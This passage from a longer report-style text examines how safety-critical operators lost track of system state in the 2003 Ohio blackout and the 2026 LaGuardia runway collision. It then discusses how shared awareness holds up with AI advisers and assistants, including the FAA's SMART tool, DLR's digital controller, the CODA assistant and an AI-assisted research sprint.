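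Physical throttles would therefore have made the second major error at Singapore much easier to catch, but they would not have shown the helmsman that steering control was at the lee helm. To recognize that, the crew needed a clearer display of which station was in control, or a habit of asking one another before declaring a failure.

There is little evidence on how well the changes worked. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* reports that sailors overwhelmingly said they preferred physical controls, but the Navy asked them before it had fitted the new throttles, and their preference doesn't show that the throttles are safer. Collisions are too rare to show whether a new control helps. A more informative test would be to transfer control between stations unexpectedly in a simulator, with the old and new consoles, and measure how long crews take to work out which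 station has the steering and whether the throttles match.

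## Warning systems that stayed silent: the 2003 blackout and LaGuardia 2026

The McCain's captain distrusted a steering system that had given him too many false alarms. A warning system can also fail by giving no alarm when something is wrong, which is harder to notice because operators expect no alarms on a normal day. This happened in an Ohio control room before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, and in the tower at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026, when a landing jet hit a fire truck.

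### How operators watch a power grid

The blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, some of them for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It began in northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

Operators in a grid control room balance supply and demand and keep power lines within their limits. They can't watch every switch and voltage at once, so alarm software checks the incoming measurements and alerts them when a switch opens or a reading passes a limit. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and helps the companies in it deal with emergencies. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 control areas. PJM was the coordinator for American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring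 company to the south.

Operators must run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 500. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each and neither is overloaded. But if another then failed, the last line would have to carry all 900. The rules in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes after a failure to make the grid safe against the next one.

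Operators need software to see the danger because it lies in what would happen if a line or generator failed. A state estimator combines measurements with a model of which lines are in service, and calculates the voltages and flows across the grid. If the model includes a line that is actually out, the measurements don't fit the model and the estimator may find no solution. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from the estimator's result and simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time to identify what would overload.

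### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data queued behind it, but the operators' screens showed no new alarms. The system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed.

At 14:41 the computer running the alarms failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The stalled alarm software moved with them, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both computers paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08. The staff checked that all the expected programs were running and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program, though running, was still stuck. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and there is no sign that they had told them about the failures.

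The operators had other clues. With both computers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a straight line, and nobody seems to have noticed. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written that entry later.

Meanwhile, trees had grown too close to FirstEnergy's lines. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit.

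| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Probably nobody |
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | AEP |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main and backup computers fail | FirstEnergy's computer staff |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line fails | Apparently no control room, though MISO had received the data |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails | A tree-trimming crew, which later reported the wrong line |
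| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line fails for good | AEP, which told FirstEnergy at 15:45 |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line fails, and the blackout starts to spread | |

The loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line didn't overload anything, but it left the grid unable to survive certain further failures. FirstEnergy's operators could have discovered this by running their contingency analysis, but they didn't run it routinely and had no reason to run it for a line they thought was working. The Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes later, so even if they had known about the first failure, they would have had little time to respond.

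### The coordinator's estimator

MISO existed partly to catch what a single company missed, but its state estimator was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04. The estimator first failed because its model included a line that was out of service. To fix this, an analyst turned off the automatic trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the model and got a good result by about 13:00, but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch.

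This was mode confusion, because he thought the estimator was running automatically when it would run only if someone started it. Someone discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but by then another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had failed in an area that PJM oversaw. MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically, and a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The analysis worked again at 15:41, after MISO called PJM to check. Stuart-Atlanta's failure had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, but it disabled the tool that could have revealed FirstEnergy's problem.

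MISO also received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's grid. Its operators had to look up each switch separately to learn which line was affected, and they missed the alarms. They discovered the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line that evening, when they reviewed the log.

### Why the telephone calls did not help

AEP, which owned the other end of Star-South Canton, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about the line's brief disconnection. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that equipment at the site had confirmed the event. The operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem.

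FirstEnergy's lack of alarms then misled AEP too. An AEP technician at the site had verified the event, but a minute after the call AEP decided to treat its own correct data as a "fluke" and looked for a fault in its own equipment.

From 15:35 the calls came faster. A power plant reported voltage spikes, another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened, and an operator at the Perry nuclear plant said he knew "something ain't right". At 15:36 MISO warned about the effects of losing the Hanna-Juniper line, which had already failed at 15:32. A FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". One of his colleagues told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick", but not until 15:42.

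When a caller reports a failure that set off no alarm, the operator must decide whether to doubt the caller or the alarms. Suppose one report in ten is wrong. If the alarms work, only the wrong reports arrive without an alarm, but if the alarms are dead, every report does. Each report without an alarm therefore makes the odds that the alarms are dead ten times higher.

| Independent reports without an alarm | Chance that the alarms are dead |
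|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

On these invented figures, it was reasonable to doubt AEP's first call. But if three operators each took one call and told no one about it, each would put the chance at 9 percent, even though the three calls together would justify 91 percent. The real calls were less clear-cut, because AEP's first two were about the same event and so were not independent, and several callers reported voltage swings rather than failed lines.

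The Task Force found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues, and considered this the most critical reason they were slow to recognize the emergency. One operator worked across the hall from the others. Each operator kept a handwritten log, and the room had no wall map of the grid to show everyone which lines were out.

The control rooms also disagreed about what counted as an overload. FirstEnergy rated the Sammis-Star line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of power flow), while AEP, PJM and MISO used an emergency limit of 1,076. They would have treated a flow of 1,200 as an emergency, while FirstEnergy would have considered it normal. When PJM called at 15:56 to say that the line was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload and believed the main problem lay with AEP.

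### What could have stopped the blackout

By this stage, reducing the load on the lines meant cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron. Investigators estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, before Sammis-Star failed could have prevented the wider blackout, though they also wrote that 15:46 might already have been too late. In their simulations, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have saved Sammis-Star, so the delay meant that more load had to be cut, with less certainty that it would work.

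The blackout had causes beyond any one piece of software. The Task Force named four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its inadequate situational awareness, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the coordinators. The gaps it listed under situational awareness included the lack of a procedure for testing the alarms after a repair.

### Alarms that report their own failure

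At the time, the industry's standards body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), relied on voluntary compliance. Its investigation report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell MISO that it had lost a critical control-room function. Such a warning could have led MISO and the neighbouring companies to watch FirstEnergy's grid more closely.

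The Task Force recommended making reliability standards mandatory, and BTW Media reports that Congress and the federal energy regulator later did so. One standard, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software fails, and NERC requires the same of reliability coordinators. The requirement was slow to arrive, and NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2015) was still a draft more than twelve years after the blackout.

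In a common design, the alarm software sends a "heartbeat" signal at regular intervals, and a monitor raises an alarm if the signal stops. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stall in the alarm software must not also disable the monitor. This matters because the fault at FirstEnergy carried over to the backup computer that was supposed to protect against it.

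A heartbeat signal that only confirmed the program was running would have missed the fault in FirstEnergy's stuck software, as the computer staff's checks did. A stronger test would create an artificial alarm every few minutes and check that it reached the operators' screens.

The first major line was lost 51 minutes after the alarms stalled. With a heartbeat, FirstEnergy's operators would very probably have learned of the failure well before then. This would have given them a reason to check their screens by hand and to take AEP's calls seriously. But the requirement only covers notifying a company's own operators. An operator at a neighbouring company who hears "we have no alarms" on the telephone still needs to know whether the alarms are working.

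### The runway at LaGuardia

In the LaGuardia collision, the warning system was working but could not interpret what it detected. This account mostly follows the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which gives facts but does not identify causes.

Two controllers were in the tower late on 22 March. The local controller was responsible for the runways, and the ground controller was responsible for taxiing aircraft and in charge of the shift. At 23:31 a United Airlines aircraft that had twice abandoned its takeoff declared an emergency because of an odour on board. While the ground controller coordinated the response, the local controller began giving instructions on both their radio frequencies.

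Seven emergency vehicles set off towards the United aircraft and had to cross runway 4. Truck 7, which was due to lead, tried to call the tower, but another transmission blocked the call. After a second attempt, its crew arranged for Truck 1, a fire truck, to call instead, and Truck 1 moved to the front.

| Seconds before collision | Event | Who could know about it |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | The local controller clears an Air Canada Express jet to land on runway 4 | Anyone listening to the tower frequency |
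| 40 | He asks which vehicle needs to cross a runway | The same |
| 33 | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets runway 4 | Crews facing the runway |
| 20 | He clears Truck 1 and the vehicles with it to cross, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground | Anyone listening to the tower frequency |
| 17 | Truck 1 repeats the clearance and starts moving | The same |
| About 10 | The controller first tells the truck to stop | The same |
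| 7 | The jet touches down. The truck has passed the line where it should wait for the runway | People who could see them |
| 4 | He tells the truck to stop again | Anyone listening to the tower frequency |
| 3 | The red lights go out | Crews facing the runway |
| 2 | The truck enters the runway at 30 miles per hour | People who could see it |

The jet hit the truck at about 104 miles per hour. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

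The local controller had issued both the landing clearance and the truck's clearance himself, so he did not need a colleague to tell him about the landing. He was responsible for the runways even when the ground controller was free. The new division of work gave him a second frequency to handle and left his colleague busy, but investigators have not said whether it contributed to his clearing the truck.

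### Why the truck got a warning and the tower did not

LaGuardia had a surveillance system called ASDE-X, which combines radar with signals from transponders and other sensors to track aircraft and vehicles on the ground. It shows them on screens in the tower and sounds an alert if it predicts a conflict, but it gave no alert that night.

None of the seven vehicles had a transponder. They were standing close together, so their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and the screens showed two targets instead of seven. The system could not establish a reliable track for Truck 1, so it had no path to compare with the jet's.

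The red lights worked because they needed less information. ASDE-X turns them on when an aircraft approaches the runway, even if the system has detected nothing on the taxiway. It therefore warned the truck's crew about the jet without alerting the controller to the truck.

The warning lights were on when the controller cleared the truck to cross. CNN's *Firefighter heard 'stop stop stop' before deadly LaGuardia collision* explains that the lights meant the truck should not proceed. They stayed on until the truck reached the edge of the runway, then went out about three seconds before the collision. The system is designed to turn them off two or three seconds before a landing aircraft passes. Dark lights can therefore mean that no aircraft is coming or that one is about to pass, so a driver must not treat them as permission to cross.

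Truck 1 also had a tablet that could show nearby aircraft and vehicles and give an alert when the truck approached a runway, but it could not warn of a collision.

The controller first ordered the truck to stop before it reached the waiting line, but immediately after giving an instruction to another aircraft. The firefighter who operated the truck's water turret remembered hearing "stop stop stop" and not knowing who it was for. When he heard another order to stop, this time with the truck's call sign, he realized it was for his crew, and then that they were on the runway. At the time of the second order in the NTSB's timeline, the truck was just over 100 feet from the runway and moving at about 43 feet a second, so its driver had little more than two seconds to react and stop.

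Truck 7's driver also saw the jet and radioed "stop stop stop", but no recording exists of the messages between the vehicles. About 13 seconds before touchdown, the jet's cockpit recorder picked up Truck 1's request and the clearance to cross, so the pilots could have heard them. It is unknown whether the pilots understood what this meant for their landing.

### What investigators have not established

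The most important open questions are why the controller cleared the truck and why its crew drove past the red lights. The crew may not have seen the lights, or may have thought the clearance overrode them. It is also not known whether the controller looked at his surveillance screen or relied on the lack of an alert, only that he got no alert that might have made him look again. The recorded calls from FirstEnergy, by contrast, show operators treating the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong.

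Minutes after the event, a controller told another pilot, "I messed up." The remark shows how he saw it then, but it doesn't explain the mistake or why nothing caught it in time.

In August 2026, KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, a CNN story citing an unnamed source, reported that two other controllers had gone home early. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that the FAA wanted to dismiss them. The NTSB had found in April that having two controllers in the tower was consistent with the schedule, and it is unclear whether the other two should still have been on duty when the collision happened. A third controller might have taken over one of the frequencies, just as a second controller at Überlingen might have handled the other aircraft. KSL expected the final report around early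 2027.

### Transponders on vehicles

The FAA had recommended in May 2025 that airports fit transponders to emergency vehicles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. CBS News' *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles* reports that LaGuardia's operator now plans to install them at its three major airports. The FAA still doesn't require them. CBS News asked the 35 airports with ASDE-X, and 26 said at least some of their vehicles had transponders.

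Cost is one obstacle, but it seems modest. The FAA (2026) announced in May that it would spend $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own airport vehicles, or roughly $8,700 per vehicle.

Transponders would have let ASDE-X tell the seven vehicles apart and might have produced an alert. The truck started moving 17 seconds before the collision, and the controller told it to stop about seven seconds later. If the system could predict a conflict only once the truck was moving, an alert would have gained at most about seven seconds. That could have been enough, since the truck was still moving slowly, but the controller would also have had to make clear whom he was telling to stop.

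Equipping only some vehicles in a fleet with transponders poses another risk, because controllers who get used to seeing labelled vehicles may forget that others have no label. Some airports, including Boston and Denver, therefore require vehicles without transponders to get permission before going near a runway.

A heartbeat signal would not have helped at LaGuardia, because ASDE-X was running normally. The system would have had to show controllers that it could not track the vehicles on that taxiway, for instance by marking the area on their screens. Such a mark would be useful only if it were rare, because controllers would soon ignore one that appeared whenever a few vehicles stood close together.

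### When the lights and the clearance disagree

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had to choose between an order to descend and automatic advice to climb, and either could be fatal. A truck driver waiting at a runway has a safer choice, which is to stay there. Drivers can therefore follow a simple rule of crossing only if the controller has given permission and the red lights are off, and stopping if either changes before they reach the runway. A driver already on the runway should leave it rather than stop.

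Crews following the rule would also give the tower information. If Truck 1's crew had replied that they could not cross because the lights were red, the controller would have had a reason to look for the jet. The same approach would help when an order names nobody. A driver approaching a runway who hears "stop" should stop, then ask whether the order was meant for them. Controllers can help by saying the call sign before the order.

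Stopping delays a crew that is hurrying to an emergency, and drivers may learn to ignore lights that are often red for no reason. But the delay is usually a few seconds, whereas FirstEnergy's operators would have had to cut off power to many customers on a suspicion. Grid operators therefore need better evidence before they act, which makes it more important for them to know whether their alarms are working.

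Drivers need a written rule for red lights, but they also need to practise refusing a controller's clearance, which is harder. A realistic exercise would simulate an emergency in which a controller clears a truck to cross while the lights are red, and record how many drivers stop.

Another option is to warn drivers directly. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Honeywell and Phoenix's aviation department plan to test, in ground vehicles, a system originally designed to give pilots audible and visual alerts of a collision course. An alert in the truck would not depend on the tower's radar distinguishing seven vehicles or on the controller finding the right words in time. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (Walsh, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the FAA to review such technologies, along with vehicle operations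 and drivers' training.

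## AI advice for air traffic managers and controllers

The alerts that might have helped at LaGuardia concerned a collision only seconds away. The FAA's new AI system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), predicts where traffic will back up, often hours in advance, and suggests how to avoid it. SMART went into limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026. It now covers all 22 of the FAA's en-route centres, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). A single recommendation can concern FAA planners, several of these centres and an airline, so each may need to know what the others have done about it.

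### How a recommendation becomes a new route

Air Space Intelligence designed SMART for traffic managers. While controllers keep individual aircraft apart from minute to minute, traffic managers try to stop too many aircraft from arriving in the same place at once. For instance, if a storm will halve the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, they may delay departures or reroute flights.

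SMART draws on about 200 streams of data. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, these include flight paths, weather, airport capacity, controller staffing and air traffic control communications. SMART uses them to forecast traffic and suggest routes and departure times, which it updates as conditions change. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* also mentions identifying potential "conflicts" before they occur. These seem to be mainly clashes between plans, such as too many flights due in one area, rather than the close encounters that controllers' alerts predict.

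One way a suggestion can affect a flight is through the FAA. Ryan describes it passing from specialists in Washington to the Command Center, which manages traffic nationally, and then to local managers. According to an FAA statement in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, FAA staff review every recommendation, and local leaders can "accept or pass on" it. ExecutiveGov takes this to mean accept or reject.

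The second way is through the airline, which submits a plan for each flight. On 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for these plans, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that he had said in October that the FAA would also give airlines recommendations on their schedules. Officials stress that a human always decides, but that human may be a manager at the Command Center, a manager at a local facility or an airline dispatcher, who plans and follows flights.

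### The arguments over SMART

The FAA's case is partly about shared awareness. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bedford says that no FAA facility has a unified view of the whole national airspace. Airlines and the FAA also often plan with different data and on different timelines, so they may discover a problem only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air. A shared forecast is a sensible response to these problems.

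At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. Nineteen flights bound for Washington's Reagan airport had to divert, and he said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route them around the storm. This is plausible, but he was judging in hindsight, and managers would still have had to act on the forecast in time.

According to FAA figures in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, SMART helped reroute 180 flights between the September launch and 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is three to four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. The figures don't show how many recommendations people turned down, or how much time experienced managers would have saved without SMART. An acceptance rate would be particularly useful, since controllers in the earlier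 NASA simulation seldom used a tool's solutions.

Critics mostly object to how the FAA introduced SMART. Twenty-four House Democrats complained that the agency had expanded it nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford said that aviation organisations had asked to try it on routes outside the Washington region. When a congressman pressed him for the benchmarks that showed SMART was ready, he cited a safety officer assigned to the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but no benchmarks. Without benchmarks set in advance, it is unclear what result would have led the FAA to wait.

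Frontline workers also had little part in the preparations. WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, as saying that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", so it could not say how SMART would affect controllers. By contrast, ExecutiveGov quotes the head of Delta Air Lines as saying that his company is "actively engaged in the development process". FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* describes a letter from lawmakers, which says that frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

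The FAA expects SMART to reduce controllers' stress and improve their awareness, so it expects SMART to affect their work. This weakens the argument the FAA could make that controllers needed little say because SMART doesn't change their procedures. Controllers would also be the first to notice if a route that looked efficient on a planning screen produced an awkward crossing in a busy sector.

Some other criticisms are weaker. Lawmakers worry that SMART could "hallucinate" safety-critical information. This word usually describes text generators that invent facts, whereas the FAA describes SMART as predictive AI, for which a bad forecast is the more obvious danger. A nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion, also raised suspicion about SMART. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor, and the timing alone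 is little reason to doubt this.

In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, retired controller Dave Riley calls SMART a step in the right direction but says it won't solve the shortage of controllers. Better planning can spread traffic more evenly, but it doesn't provide a second person for a sector that needs one.

### Who learns what happened to a recommendation

The FAA promises a "shared" view of the airspace, but people can share a forecast without knowing what decisions others have made based on it. The FAA's public descriptions cover the forecast much better than those decisions.

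| Person | Access that the FAA has described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Local traffic manager | Can accept or decline a recommendation | Whether the manager records a reason, and who can read it |
| Manager at a neighbouring facility | Shared view of schedules, weather and capacity | Whether this view includes the first manager's decision |
| Controller at a radar screen | SMART is separate from the systems used to keep aircraft apart | Whether anyone tells the controller which changes came from SMART |
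| Airline dispatcher | The shared view, and recommendations on the airline's flights | Whether the dispatcher sees that a manager declined a recommendation, and why |

Keeping the systems separate makes a fault in SMART less likely to disturb the controller's radar display, but a route suggested by SMART may then look like any other. A controller who didn't know the route's purpose might offer the crew a shortcut, as controllers often do, and send the flight back towards the congestion that the route was supposed to avoid.

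An invented example shows why a facility needs to know when its neighbour refuses a suggestion. A storm blocks the usual route of 20 flights, and SMART suggests sending 10 north through one centre and 10 south through another. Each centre can handle 12 extra flights. The northern manager accepts. The southern manager is short of controllers and declines, so the airlines send their southern flights north as well. The northern centre now has 20 extra flights, eight more than it can handle. Both managers had the same forecast and made reasonable decisions. The Command Center could prevent the overload only if it learned of the refusal before the airlines changed their plans.

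Continuous updates can also leave people with different ideas of what was agreed. A manager might accept a suggestion at 14:00, and a dispatcher who looks at 14:10 might see a different one and think the manager accepted that. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider frequent changes one way an AI adviser can fail. They analyse an imaginary system that recommends a landing order to a controller. If its advice is hard to understand in the time available, the controller may start ignoring it or follow it without understanding it.

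The analysis covers one controller and one system. When advice is unstable, two users can also end up discussing different versions of it without realizing it. A simple remedy would be to number and timestamp each recommendation and keep the accepted version visible after SMART produces a new one.

Alaska Airlines and other carriers use a similar planning tool, Flyways AI, which Air Space Intelligence sells to airline dispatchers. Published accounts do not explain whether Flyways and SMART share forecasts, or whether they would recommend the same route for the same flight. A dispatcher and a traffic manager whose tools disagree may each think the other is ignoring good advice. If both tools rely on the same model, their agreement is not an independent check.

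### A digital controller with a picture of its own

SMART leaves separation to people, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) are developing AI that would share this work. *Synergies in the Skies* (Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital controller" that works beside a human in the same sector. Each handles complete flights, and the digital controller can make and carry out decisions without confirmation. The researchers divide the work by flight so that the human still controls some of the aircraft and has to keep following the traffic, because people who only supervise automation tend to lose track of what is happening.

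*Synergies in the Skies* presents a design and a worked example, not an experiment. No controllers took part, and the researchers did not measure anyone's awareness. Their aim was to give the computer a picture of the traffic comparable to a controller's, including how controllers prefer to route flights. Several programs build this picture:

- One program finds the places where recorded flight paths cross and links them into a network of commonly used routes. The researchers treat this network as the controllers' mental model, since controllers often send flights along more direct paths than the official routes.
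- Another measures how closely current flights follow each stored network, to work out which one the controllers are using.
- A third scores the complexity of each junction from 0 to 10. It looks at pairs of flights that pass the junction within five minutes of each other. Two flights arriving on crossing paths get a weight of 10, compared with 2 for flights that leave on diverging paths and 1 for flights that follow the same path.
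- Two more programs map where traffic is dense and where flights are likely to come too close together.

The researchers tested this on six hours of recorded traffic from one night in 2017, covering 432 flights in and around a sector in northern Germany. Controllers had already resolved the conflicts in the real traffic, so the researchers created artificial ones by changing one flight's level. In the example, one aircraft was on course to meet two others, about five minutes apart. The computer calculated three alternative paths for each of those two: a short one, one close to the original path, and one that followed the controllers' usual network. Paths along the network left the most distance between aircraft but required longer detours. The computer chose the network path for the first of the two and the path closest to the original for the second.

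The example shows that the programs can work together, but it is weak evidence that the computer understood the controllers. The computer had only two networks to choose from, both apparently built from the same night's traffic. It chose the one that better matched the flights between 02:00 and 06:00, most of which came after the conflicts at about 02:40. A digital controller at work would have only predictions of those later flights.

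A controller's past routes may also differ from what the controller intends now. Suppose a controller usually turns aircraft north around a busy junction, but is about to turn one south because a pilot has reported turbulence. The network would suggest north. To predict the turn south, the computer would need the pilot's report or input from the controller.

The design does much less to help the human understand the computer. A shared mental model requires understanding in both directions, because each partner has to anticipate what the other will do. When the computer finds a conflict, it shows the controller possible solutions. If the controller doesn't choose one, the computer selects one and applies it. A controller who was busy with other traffic could see the list later and think the choice is still open when an aircraft in the conflict is already turning. *Synergies in the Skies* leaves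 the question of how to share the computer's picture without overwhelming the human for later work.

*Collaborative Air Traffic Control* (Gerdes, Wüstenbecker and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with eight controllers, held before a study with ten that was planned for the end of 2025. The controllers preferred solutions that resembled a human's, put safety first and kept delays small. They also stressed the importance of intuition and of patterns they had learned in their own sectors. Familiar solutions are probably easier to anticipate, so this preference supports the idea of learning from past routes. But it doesn't show that controllers can predict what the digital controller will do. The researchers could test this directly by pausing a simulation and asking the human controller what the digital one was about to do.

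DLR has since tried its digital controller with European controllers. Its announcement, *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, presents the system as a way for one person to run a sector alone. This would help with staff shortages, but it would also remove the colleague in the next seat, who sometimes notices what the radar controller has missed. To replace that colleague fully, the digital controller would have to catch the radar controller's mistakes as well as handle its own flights.

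### An assistant that changes modes by itself

A European project called CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) uses AI only for support tasks that are less critical than keeping aircraft separated. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that has three modes and takes more initiative from one to the next. The last column of the table follows from their definitions of the modes.

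| Mode | What the assistant does | If the controller does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The task remains undone |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends an action and waits for confirmation | The task remains undone |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts an action and notifies the controller, who can veto it | The assistant completes the task |

Not responding therefore has opposite effects in the two proactive modes. Suppose the assistant proposes sending a routine message to the next sector, and the controller decides against it. In Proactive-Light, the controller can ignore the proposal, and the message won't be sent. Ignoring it in Proactive-Strong is a mode error, because the assistant then sends the message.

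The assistant also changes modes by itself, based on how much traffic there is, how many tasks the controller has, and an estimate of how ready the controller is to handle them. Brain activity and other physiological signals could contribute to this estimate. The assistant uses predictions as well as current conditions, so it can offer more help before a busy period begins. Changing modes early makes sense because an overloaded controller has little attention to spare for the change. But the controller may not yet see a reason for the change, and so may not expect it.

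Veyrié and colleagues designed an interface that shows the assistant's current mode, the actions it proposes and who is responsible for each task, along with short explanations. They based the design partly on workshops with expert controllers about which tasks the assistant could take over, how much warning it should give and how much it should explain. However, the paper reports no measurement of whether controllers using the interface know which mode is active. The eye-tracking experiment with Boeing 747 pilots showed that displaying the mode may not be enough.

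A second controller would complicate this further. If the assistant moves to Proactive-Strong because the radar controller seems tired, the data controller needs to know too. Otherwise the data controller might do a task that the assistant has already started, or leave a proposal unanswered, believing that nothing will happen. A test could change the mode for one controller during a simulation and ask their partner to say who would carry out the next task.

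### What European regulators ask for

EASA's *AI Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), which is guidance rather than regulation, uses Level 2 for systems in which people and AI work together under human oversight. At Level 2A, called cooperation, the AI performs predefined tasks to help the human. At Level 2B, called collaboration, the human and the AI pursue a goal jointly and can reallocate tasks as they go.

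*Synergies in the Skies* explains that communication and shared situational awareness are essential to collaboration but not to cooperation. A person can work with a tool that always does the same job once they know what that job is, but if the division of work can change, they also need to know what the AI is responsible for now. EASA's guidance therefore includes objectives for both the system's own situational awareness and the awareness it shares with the user.

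The DLR researchers place their digital controller at Level 2B. Veyrié and colleagues more cautiously describe CODA as an early exploration rather than a mature Level 2B system. They report that EASA wants developers to preserve human oversight, give users timely information they can understand, and document how the human and the AI divide tasks.

Both groups describe situational awareness as shared between "the human" and the AI. This description fits a controller working alone with a digital partner, but a system could share awareness with each of two controllers and still leave each unaware of what it had told the other. For example, if two aircraft were heading for the same level on crossing paths, the AI might tell the radar controller about one and the data controller about the other. Each controller's picture would match part of the AI's, but neither would include both aircraft.

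The AI would have both facts, so it might resolve the conflict before either controller noticed. But if it failed at that moment, the controllers taking over would have to discover the problem by comparing what each knew. Assessments for two-controller sectors should therefore include such a failure and measure how long the pair takes to find out which aircraft the AI was handling and the instructions it had given each one.

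## Teams in which each person works with an AI assistant

The controllers in the German digital-controller project would share one AI partner. In many offices, each member of a team instead directs a separate assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in a private session. Colleagues see the resulting document, analysis or code, but not what the person asked for, which files the assistant used, or what it tried and dropped.

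An instruction given early in a session with an AI assistant can work like a mode, because it changes what later requests produce. Suppose Maya and Tom are comparing customer complaints over two years. Maya tells her assistant to remove duplicates and then asks it to count this year's complaints, and it counts 800 among 1,000 entries. Tom's assistant counts all 900 of last year's entries, including duplicates. They report that complaints fell by 11 percent, but if duplicates were counted in both years, complaints rose by 11 percent. Both assistants followed their instructions. Maya has no reason to think that Tom counted differently, and Tom sees only her total.

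A cockpit has a fixed set of modes that both pilots can learn, and a display that shows which one is active. An AI assistant has no fixed set of modes, since people can give it any instruction in ordinary language. Even the person who gave the instructions can lose track of them. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), all 14 developers who ran several AI coding sessions at once reported that coordinating and monitoring them took effort. One developer sometimes missed alerts from one session while absorbed in another. A colleague who can't see the sessions has even less information about them.

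### A 100-minute research sprint

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, describe three teams that worked this way. Each team had four applied AI researchers who already knew the tools. The teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on how to capture the way a research idea evolves and find its gaps when people work with AI agents. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and nobody told them how to divide the work. Fixed cutoffs separated the stages of choosing an idea, designing the study, carrying it out, analysing the results and writing.

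A silent observer sat with each team and logged each use of AI and whether the team accepted, modified or rejected the result. Participants answered short surveys between stages and took part in a critical debrief at the end. Seventeen people were involved, including an organiser and a critic.

The assistants produced material faster than the teams could check it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Two teams admitted, in the same words, that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment.

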